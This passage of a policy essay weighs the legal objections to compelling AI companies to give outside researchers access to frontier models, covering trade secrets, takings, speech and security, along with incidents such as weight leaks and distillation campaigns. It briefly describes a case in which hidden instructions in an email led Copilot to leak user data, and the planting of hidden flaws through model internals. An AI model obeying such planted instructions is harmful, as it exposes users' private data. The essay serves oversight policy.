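Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted such a review. In a pilot in February and March, they and Anthropic each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, none of the four companies removed anything important to its conclusions. Redaction on the scale of the October assessment is therefore not inevitable, and may depend on how close the subject is to what competitors most want to know.

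### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who chooses the researcher? | Who chooses the question? | Who sets the level of access? | Who can block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A regulator, from applicants who meet fixed conditions | The researcher, within systemic risks | The regulator, after hearing the platform | The platform has no veto, and researchers must publish their results |
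| AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Code of Practice, after release | The company, under criteria it publishes | The evaluator | The company, above a minimum | The company can usually delay for up to 30 working days |
| *New York Times* case | The parties, under the judge's orders | The parties, within their claims | The judge | The judge, through the protective order |
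| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic, by choosing METR | METR, on risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto but can require cuts in set categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves each person | Both, by agreement | OpenAI | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and nothing on internal-only models may appear |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, by invitation | Both, by agreement | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

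The voluntary schemes weaken one premise of the case for compelled access, that companies will not grant enough access unless forced. When Harrington and Vermeulen studied six companies in 2024, outsiders had trouble finding out which version of a model they were using. Two years later, OpenAI was letting outsiders read raw chains of thought in its offices, without any law requiring it. Advocates of compulsion now have to explain what access the companies with voluntary schemes still withhold.

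One reason to compel access is that voluntary access is unreliable. The companies offered embedded access in the months after embarrassing incidents and under political pressure, and they can stop when either fades. Altman narrowed his pledge between September and November, and nobody could hold him to it. Compelled access can still be slow or limited, as X's long resistance shows, but somebody has the power to insist on it.

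The voluntary schemes have admitted only a few specialist organisations chosen by the companies, and METR has taken part in most of them. These organisations are well qualified, and a few such auditors may be enough to check a company's risk report. But a university team that wants to examine a chatbot's activations for signs of concealed aims cannot apply to any of these schemes. Only Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets any researcher who meets its stated conditions apply, and it gives access only to platforms' data.

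A law for AI models could combine the Digital Services Act's application process, vetting and limited right to object with the AI Act's power to require access to the model itself. It could also adopt the Code of Practice's limit on how long a company may delay publication of the results. The companies' own pilots have made it harder for them to argue that outsiders cannot work safely inside their buildings, but they can still argue that admitting six people they chose is different from admitting sixty chosen by a regulator.

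## Trade secrets, property and speech objections

If a law let a regulator choose an AI company's evaluators, the company would lose some control over who learns its secrets. It could object on that ground, which copyright owners seldom need to do because most of their works are already on sale.

### What a company could lose

The companies have a strong case against publication. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet its weights fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who copies them has the finished product. Training methods are even easier to pass on. A rival who hears that one way of filtering data worked and three others failed can skip months of experiments. Internal test results can show competitors what the next model will be good at and attackers where it is weak.

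Publishing a trade secret also can't be undone. A novelist whose book is pirated still owns the copyright and can sue the next pirate, but once a trade secret is public, its owner generally has no claim against strangers who use it. The researcher who leaked it could hardly pay for the loss. Even without a leak, a researcher who learns why a model works so well would still have that knowledge if they later went to work for a competitor.

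xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets out this position in detail in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed against a California law on training data. It argues that if it disclosed its data sources, rivals would immediately acquire any they lacked, and that companies will not pay for research if they cannot protect the results. To show that it guards its datasets, it describes confidentiality terms, security alerts, and rules that give employees access only to the data they need and only for the length of a project.

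Those precautions also support the other side's case, because they show that a secret can remain secret after many people have seen it under strict conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. Confidential access risks leaks, but unlike publication, it doesn't by itself end the secrecy.

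### What trade secret law already allows

Trade secret law prohibits wrongfully obtaining or using confidential information. In 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. OpenAI had hired former xAI employees, but the judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from them.

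Working out a trade secret for oneself is usually lawful. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery from the "improper means" it forbids. Goyal and colleagues note that even API access can let outsiders reverse engineer some characteristics of a model. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used API access to recover one layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of publicly available insurance quotes could still be improper means.

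The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has similar rules. Article 3 allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, although, according to the preamble, a contract may forbid reverse engineering. Article 5 protects people who exercise freedom of expression, reveal wrongdoing to serve the general public interest, or protect another legitimate interest that the law recognises. An employee who exposed a company's false safety claims might qualify. But these rules help only people who already have access to the information, so, like copyright's research exceptions, they would not get our university team access to the system.

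Article 1 is more useful to legislators because it leaves intact any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to public authorities for reasons of public interest. University researchers are neither the whole public nor an authority. A careful drafter might therefore give the right of access to a regulator that appoints researchers, or rely on Article 3(2), which makes it lawful to acquire a secret where EU or national law requires or allows it.

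International trade law also permits some disclosure of secret data. Article 39.3 of TRIPS covers undisclosed test data that governments require before approving medicines and farm chemicals with new active ingredients. Governments must protect the data against unfair commercial use. They must also protect it against disclosure, "except where necessary to protect the public" or unless they take steps to ensure that the data are protected against such use.

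The article does not cover AI models, but it is a useful precedent because it allows a regulator to publish test results when people need to know about a danger, and to publish less urgent results if it forbids rivals to exploit them. Giving researchers confidential access is a milder step than either kind of publication.

### A fair use defence for secrets

In *Trade Secret Fair Use* (2014), the American law professor Deepa Varadarajan argued that companies increasingly use secrecy to keep information from consumers, watchdogs and people who could improve on it, as well as from competitors who would copy it. Varadarajan proposed adding a defence to trade secret law comparable to fair use in copyright, which lets judges weigh the social benefit of an unauthorised use. The defence could protect someone who disclosed information for public health reasons or substantially improved on what they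 took.

One objection is that trade secret law needs such a defence less than copyright does, because it already permits reverse engineering. This objection is weak for AI, because nobody can reconstruct a large model's activations by prompting it. A better objection is that mistakes would do more harm than in copyright, because someone who publishes a secret, wrongly believing a court will call it fair, may destroy the secret. Uncertainty about what courts will call fair would also deter cautious universities, as it does with fair use in copyright.

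Limiting the defence to research that does not disclose the secret would address much of this objection. A researcher could study leaked internal test results and publish a conclusion about safety without reprinting the results. The defence would still not oblige a company to give researchers access, and it would reward people for obtaining secrets without permission. It is therefore a poor basis for hosted access, though it could protect researchers who receive information from a whistleblower.

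### When disclosure takes property

In the United States, a company could argue that compelled access takes its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, as Valancourt Books argued about legal deposit. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the amendment's Takings Clause.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get permission to sell pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to consider it when judging competitors' applications. The outcome of Monsanto's legal challenge depended on the rules for disclosing and using the data that were in force when the company submitted it.

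| Date of submission | What the law told the company | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It made no promise of confidentiality. | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The company could mark data as trade secrets, and the government promised to protect them. | Yes, if it destroyed the value of a secret |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could publish health and safety data, and competitors could eventually rely on the data. | No |

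A company that knew the rules in 1978 could withhold its data and stay out of the American pesticide market, or submit the data and get a licence. The justices treated submitting data for a licence as a voluntary exchange. Monsanto could claim compensation for data from the middle period, but it could not stop the scheme.

Congress might therefore announce that companies releasing powerful models after a certain date must give approved researchers access. But pesticide makers needed a licence, and AI companies mostly don't. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," wrote Chief Justice Roberts. A dangerous model seems closer to a pesticide, but an ordinary customer service chatbot may be closer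 to raisins. This is another reason to compel access only to models that could do serious harm.

A product's danger does not justify every compelled disclosure. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients to the state in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down as an uncompensated taking, though the judges disagreed on the reasoning.

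The lead opinion applied the balancing test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 land-use case. Under that test, judges consider the economic harm to the owner, whether the rule upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action. Publishing the lists would have made cigarette recipes much easier to copy. The lead opinion said that a state that wants to destroy valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

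It also did not accept that permission to keep selling cigarettes was a fair return. A law requiring AI companies to publish weights would face both problems. Letting researchers examine weights confidentially would avoid most of the economic harm, and evidence that deeper access catches dangers would show the benefit.

### Inspectors and union organisers

Confidential access might still infringe a company's right to keep people out. A California rule let union organisers enter farms to speak to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a taking in itself, however little it cost the farmers. An AI company could argue that researchers are like the organisers, since the state would be forcing it to let private people into its business.

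The argument relies on a case about land, and a per se rule, which skips the balancing test, fits trade secrets badly. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Hattingh (2026) knows of no successful claim of this kind over trade secrets.

Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that the government may require access as a condition of a benefit such as a permit, if the condition relates to the reason for the permit and is roughly proportionate to the risk. He added that "government health and safety inspection regimes will generally not constitute takings", and cited pesticide regulation as an example.

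A researcher approved by a regulator to look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems resembles an inspector. Advocates of academic research want researchers to have more freedom to choose their own questions, but the resemblance weakens as that freedom grows. Requiring each project to concern a serious risk, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does, looks like a sensible compromise.

A more recent ruling favoured disclosure laws. Oregon requires drug makers to report their costs and prices to the state, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret, and may publish even a trade secret if the public interest requires it. According to the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation, a trial court found a taking even though Oregon had not published any trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), finding that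 none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the drug makers' challenge to the law as a whole. Judge Bea agreed on this point because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so nobody could reasonably have expected absolute secrecy.

The Supreme Court may overturn the ruling. In a petition to the court, the drug makers' trade body, PhRMA (2026), argues that the ruling leaves manufacturers unable ever to bring such a claim. One of the questions in the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations about their secrets. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, according to *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026). A win for the drug makers would help AI companies. If the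 drug makers lose, AI companies can still argue that regulators have never supervised them as closely as they supervise medicines.

### xAI against California

The first major test of these objections involving AI concerns a publication requirement. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes personal information, and whether the developer cleaned the data. The law applies to models released since 2022.

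xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. It argued that the law took its secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI's property claim was too abstract. The company had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle.

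Hattingh thinks a summary is unlikely to reveal much of value, because a company with a clever way to filter data can disclose that it filters without explaining how. But Hattingh considers California's argument weaker for older models. The state can argue that companies accept disclosure as a condition of doing business there, yet a company cannot now withdraw a model it released in 2022. Hattingh also suggests that disclosure to regulators could satisfy some of the public interest.

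xAI came closer to winning on speech. American courts generally treat forcing someone to speak like forbidding them to, and how closely judges examine such a law depends on the kind of speech. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires the narrowest means of serving a compelling interest. Laws on commercial speech usually face an intermediate test from the *Central Hudson* case, under which the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. A gentler test, from *Zauderer*, covers some purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

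Bernal found that AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech, because the summaries could help people choose between AI products, and applied the intermediate test. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use the information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced evidence, for instance by showing that the summaries had little practical use.

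On appeal, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels and ask for the more lenient test. They add that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

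### Why access raises fewer speech problems

If xAI wins, laws that make AI companies publish information will be harder to defend. A law requiring confidential access would be easier to defend, because the company would not have to tell the public anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Congress could require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, although the schools objected to the military's policies. The Court reasoned that the rule governed what the schools did, even though complying involved some incidental speech, such as sending emails about the recruiters. Requiring an AI company to give a researcher a login seems similar.

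Requiring companies to write explanations is more open to speech objections. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that strict scrutiny applied to parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have revealed their opinions on disputed subjects. Judge Bea similarly thought that Oregon could not make drug makers explain their pricing strategies. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to provide systems and existing records and leaving researchers to write the analysis.

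The researchers have speech rights too, and a law on confidential access would have to restrict what they publish. The nearest precedent, *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), supports a limited restriction. During a lawsuit, a court made a religious group give a newspaper information about itself. The Supreme Court upheld an order that barred the newspaper from publishing that information unless it learned the same facts elsewhere. An access law could similarly stop researchers from publishing weights or training methods they saw only because of the law. A ban on publishing their conclusions about safety would be much harder to justify.

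### Which access law would survive

Confidential access for approved researchers is the safest starting point under American law. The company keeps its secret, so the economic harm is small unless someone leaks it, and a health and safety purpose brings the access closer to the inspections that *Cedar Point* allows. The law would also need to give a company a chance to object before it is punished. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest records to the police on demand, because hotel owners could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The Digital Services Act partly meets this requirement by letting a platform ask the regulator to amend a request.

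Limiting the law to future models further protects it from a takings claim, because the ruling in *Monsanto* depended on whether the company had notice. But a new model often uses methods that the company developed for an older one, so the law can still expose earlier secrets. A delay between passing the law and enforcing it would help by giving companies time to decide what to reuse. Hattingh argues that legislators have an opportunity to act now, before companies build their strategies around an expectation of secrecy. Models that a company uses only internally remain a problem, because the government has no sale to attach a condition to. Congress might have to require a permit for training or running them.

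Even if compelled access were a taking, it would be lawful if it served a public use and the company were compensated. Compensation might be modest if the access stayed confidential, covering engineers' time, computing costs and any measurable loss. But publishing the company's secrets might require paying the competitive value of the whole model, which no research programme could afford. Paying companies is therefore realistic only if the law also protects their secrets.

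A law that combined all three and applied only to high-risk models would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. This is an inference from cases about pesticides, cigarettes and farms, and no court has ruled on such a law for AI.

### What happened when Europe opened drug trials

Finally, the companies could argue that even a constitutional law would discourage investment. European drug regulation is a hard test of this claim because it went well beyond confidential access.

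The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, began releasing companies' clinical study reports on request around 2010. These reports describe in detail how a trial worked and what happened to the patients. PTC Therapeutics, an American company, objected when a competitor asked for its report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. PTC wanted a general presumption that such reports are confidential. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice recommended that presumption, but the court rejected it in *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020).

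The judges held that a company must explain how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. The agency had already removed some details, and PTC had not shown that the rest deserved protection. PTC lost for much the same reason as xAI did in California six years later, because both companies claimed secrecy in general terms and did not give the particulars the judges wanted. An AI law could put the same burden on companies, allowing them to ask to withhold a specific training method from researchers but not to treat everything about a model as secret.

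The agency has also published reports without waiting for requests. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, anyone who registers can read them on screen, while academics and other non-commercial researchers who identify themselves can download them. The terms forbid using the documents to support a rival's application for approval. The agency suspended most publication in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam, and began to resume it in 2023.

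Researchers given only confidential access may be unable to publish their analysis, which was the issue in a Canadian case. A 2014 law let the health minister share confidential business information with people who protect public health. Peter Doshi, an American researcher, asked for trial data on several vaccines and flu drugs. Officials would release it only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused because he wanted to publish his analysis. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that a blanket demand for confidentiality was unreasonable and ordered the release. Doshi had good reason to want the full reports, because a review of such reports by a team he belonged to found that the flu drug Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and gave no good evidence of fewer hospital admissions.

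The feared collapse in investment did not happen. By the drug industry's own figures, its research spending in Europe rose from roughly €28 billion in 2010 to roughly €40 billion in 2020. The figures don't rule out a moderate loss, because Europe's share of the world total fell and spending might have grown faster without the disclosures. Comparing regions does not settle whether it would have, because the agency's rules apply to medicines sold in Europe wherever companies develop them, so a company could not escape the rules by moving its laboratories.

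Drug makers are also usually protected by patents, and EU law stops makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's trial data for eight years after approval, even if the data is public. AI companies depend more on secrecy. The European experience is therefore fairly reassuring about publishing safety test results, which resemble trial reports, but offers little evidence about publishing weights or training methods.

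Confidential access should deter investment less than publication does, as long as the secrets don't leak. Legislators could also protect developers from rivals, as the drug rules do, by barring competitors from using anything researchers learn about a model to build or improve competing models.

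## Security and misuse objections

AI companies can object that every researcher with a login gives attackers another way in, and that a rule barring competitors from using researchers' findings will not stop a thief or a foreign government. An attacker might steal the weights, copy the model's abilities by querying it at great length, misuse a version without safeguards, or exploit a weakness that researchers have published.

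### Theft of the weights

Theft of the weights is the worst outcome, because the thief can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copy. In a 2024 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of protection against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. They identified 38 distinct ways an attacker could reach the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the study.

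The clearest leak of a large model began with copies meant for researchers. In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download its language model LLaMA, and within days the full model was online for anyone to download. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained that Meta's vetting seemed minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), published by Hawley's office. VentureBeat reported that they also objected to Meta handing out the model instead of keeping it in one place and restricting access. The leak probably cost Meta little, since it later released LLaMA's successors openly, but a company that makes its money by selling access would lose far more.

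There is less public evidence of theft from the leading proprietary developers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert 2026), a Google-supported study for the British security think tank RUSI, illustrates model theft with an attempt to copy a model through its interface, not with stolen weights. For stolen know-how, it cites the case of a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage in 2025. Companies also expose material by accident, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it mistakenly made the source code of its Claude Code application public, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Insiders and mistakes would be a danger even if no outsider had access, so only the extra risk from researchers counts against an access law.

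### Copying through questions

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but rivals can also distill them without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

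Anthropic detected seven distillation campaigns against Claude between February and September 2026. The largest, by operators linked to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges between May and July and targeted Claude's written reasoning, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

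Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, but three US government agencies broadly support it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies that have copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

People trying to copy a model can get what they need from ordinary commercial accounts, so keeping researchers out would not stop them. But Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most. If a law gave researchers richer outputs than the public gets, a fake university identity would become more valuable.

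Limits on the number of queries would help. Goyal and colleagues used at most 3,000 transcripts per model in their lie-detection study. The smallest campaign that Anthropic described in February involved 50 times as many exchanges, and the largest it described in September involved about 50,000 times as many. A limit could therefore allow researchers plenty of queries and still hinder most copiers. It would have to be much tighter for access to activations, because each reply would then come with far more information about the model.

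The US agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. This could spoil honest research, because a team that asks the same question in thousands of wordings may look like a copier and could publish conclusions based on altered answers. An access law should forbid companies from altering the answers they give to approved researchers.

### Misuse of an unguarded model

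Evaluators often need a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could ask such a version for help with a cyberattack.

Criminals already get a good deal of help from the ordinary versions. In 2025, one used Claude's coding tool in an operation that may have affected 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, according to an Anthropic report cited by Hurel and colleagues. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of these, a copying case, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This may be because the restrictions on those models worked, or because the criminals didn't need such models.

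People can also strip the safeguards from an open model. The maker of WormGPT, a tool sold to criminals in 2023, claimed to have built it by fine-tuning an open model. The extra danger from a proprietary model without safeguards therefore depends on how much more it can do than the best open model.

The closest known case to misuse by an evaluator involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because it was good at finding security flaws. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They also used details from a data breach at another company to locate the model.

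The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had no indication that its own systems were affected. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 partner companies probably had access. He argued that each person Anthropic added made it more likely that one of them would let the wrong person in. His argument applies equally to a law that gives many researchers access.

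### Findings that help attackers

A criminal can read a paper about a model's weaknesses as easily as the model's developer can. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's private data. They told Microsoft first and published after it had fixed the flaw on its own servers. AI companies that host their own models can often make changes centrally too.

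Staged publication of this kind depends on developers repairing a flaw before attackers exploit it. Fortune (2026) reported after the Mythos incident that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. Leaving the details out of a paper may no longer protect anyone if an attacker can use a model to work them out. However, AI also speeds up repairs. Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

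Some weaknesses in AI models cannot be fixed quickly, because further training may hide a bad behaviour without removing it. A fixed deadline for publication could force researchers to choose between publishing too early and letting the company delay indefinitely. The EU Code of Practice's time limit handles this reasonably well, because it has an exception for dangerous findings.

### Why a clean record proves little

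No one has publicly shown that a safety researcher stole a model, copied it or used it to do harm in any of these incidents. Whoever leaked LLaMA may have received it as a researcher, but not necessarily to study safety. The Mythos case did involve an evaluation contractor's worker, whose role is close enough to a safety researcher's to worry a company considering giving researchers access.

The record is also short and incomplete. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents and that some of the threats are still hypothetical. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Few people have had deep access since then, and most were specialists whom the companies chose.

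Even a perfect record would prove little with so few people. Suppose 50 researchers had deep access for a year without a leak. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by 50, or 6 per cent per researcher per year. At that rate, a scheme with 100 similar researchers might have six leaks a year. The true rate is probably much lower, but 50 researchers over one year are too few to establish that.

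### How the danger changes with access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access but also specify how much information companies give evaluators and how much time evaluators have. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can use | What an abuser might gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, and a switch for the safety filters | Help with harmful tasks |
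| 2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Clues to the model's design, and ways round its safeguards |
| 3 | Activations, gradients, training towards a goal the evaluator defines, and the filters themselves | Much better material for reconstructing the model |

Evaluators would get at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third. At higher levels, they would also learn more about the training data and the company's own tests.

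Level 1, which is black-box access, already includes the helpful-only version of the model. A law that limited researchers to black-box access would therefore reduce the risk of theft but might not reduce the risk of misuse. Charnock and colleagues do not include a copy of the weights in Level 3, which is white-box access. The RUSI study's summary of that level does include one, which makes white-box access sound more dangerous than it has to be.

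After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated these risks using expert judgement rather than incident data. They rate the risk of theft from reading a model's internals as high, and from prompting it as medium. They consider changing the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. A host could remove most of that danger by letting researchers change only a separate copy on its own servers and deleting it afterwards.

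Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that companies could safely offer Level 2 access now. They rely largely on safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts and records of who opened which file. The comparison is sensible, but few auditors in those industries handle a single file so valuable to a hostile state.

### What each safeguard leaves unsolved

Hosted access is most effective against theft, because researchers never hold the weights. Neither Fortune nor SiliconANGLE reported that the Mythos group had copied the model, and Anthropic could in principle cut the group off. Nobody could cut off people who had copies of LLaMA's weights. A host can also cap how much data leaves its servers, which makes smuggling out the weights slow because the file is so large.

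Hosted access does not prevent the use of stolen or borrowed logins. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically. These are ordinary precautions, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that attention to the most advanced models may distract people from basic authentication and phishing protection.

A remote interpretability service is a more specialised form of hosting. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, runs large open models for researchers elsewhere. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to record or change, and the server runs it and returns the results. Our university team could study a proprietary model in the same way. The project's models are open, so it has had no secret weights to guard, but anyone hosting a proprietary model would also have to block programs that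 read out the weights.

On-site rooms keep the model and the records in the building, but they bring outsiders closer to the company's know-how. According to RAND, companies can keep weights on a few secured servers, but knowledge of how to build a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They recommend splitting knowledge up so that few people see the whole. An embedded assessor who needs to understand the whole company is hard to fit into that plan. A researcher who needs only one model's activations is easier to accommodate, and may pose less risk working remotely.

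Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, or having AI summarise it for them. A summary reduces what the auditors could leak, but they have to trust the summary.

Privacy-preserving computation could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer designed to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. It could run a researcher's secret test on a company's secret weights and reveal only the score. A zero-knowledge proof could let the company prove that it ran a particular model without showing the weights. Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. In 2025, academics also extracted secrets from several leading types of enclave using cheap equipment attached to the machine. A company that owns the machine could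 do the same to see the researcher's test.

Vetting can exclude fraudsters and people with obvious conflicts of interest, but it cannot be used to predict who will later be careless with a password. Logging can catch some of those lapses. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of the Mythos access, which gives no indication that its own logs had detected it. Logs also let a company see a team's unpublished tests and train its model to pass them. It would be better for a trusted third party to hold the logs and give the company only what it needs to investigate a suspected breach.

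Making researchers liable for misuse would deter misuse by those with careers to lose, but it would do little to stop a foreign spy using a researcher's login. Strict liability for every accident would also drive away the cautious researchers a host most wants. It seems better to combine criminal penalties for deliberate misuse with protection for researchers who follow the security rules.

### Secure centres for official statistics

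Governments have long let academics study confidential records of people and businesses. In the United States, the Census Bureau and its partners run a network of secure research centres. Researchers swear an oath of confidentiality, use the data only on the bureau's systems, and take away results only after staff have checked them. Anyone who wrongly discloses the data faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs a similar service for accredited researchers.

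British statisticians summarise the approach as the "Five Safes": safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. If one safeguard fails, the others can compensate. For example, an untrustworthy researcher still cannot download the records, and staff may notice an attempt to smuggle them out in a table.

The centres' operators have reported few breaches. Most involved researchers who cut corners, for instance by sharing a login or removing results before anyone had checked them, rather than people trying to expose someone's records. This is encouraging because thousands of academics have used such centres. But the record comes mainly from the operators, and it would probably never include a researcher who memorised a few figures.

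Checking each result separately also does not guarantee that the results are safe together. Census Bureau staff tested this by reconstructing individual records from tables the bureau had published from the 2010 census. They could confirm the identities of about 17 per cent of the population by matching those records with other data. Similarly, many small releases of activations could together reveal a lot about a model. A host would need to track the total each team has taken and consider whether several teams might combine theirs.

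The centres also attract less determined attackers than leading AI models would. Few foreign governments would spend years trying to steal British wage records, but several might do that to get a leading AI model. So although the centres are good evidence that academics can follow strict rules, they are much weaker evidence that those rules would stop a foreign government.

### A break-even calculation

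Access is worth granting when its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from leaks plus the running costs. The expected benefit is the chance that researchers find a serious flaw multiplied by the harm avoided, and the expected harm is the added chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would cause. The chance of finding a flaw should count only discoveries that nobody else would have made in time and that lead to a repair.

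The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. They describe 20 teams studying one powerful model for a year, either on a host's servers or with their own copies.

| | Hosted access | Copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a serious flaw | 2% | 2% |
| Harm avoided | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| **Expected benefit** | **$100 million** | **$100 million** |
| Added chance of a leak | 1% | 2% |
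| Harm from a leak | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm from leaks | $10 million | $200 million |
| Running costs | $20 million | $10 million |
| **Net result** | **$70 million gain** | **$110 million loss** |

The assumed harm from a leak is smaller for hosted access than for a copy of the model, which cannot be recalled once it leaks. A typical leak of hosted access would resemble the Mythos case, in which outsiders used the model until somebody stopped them.

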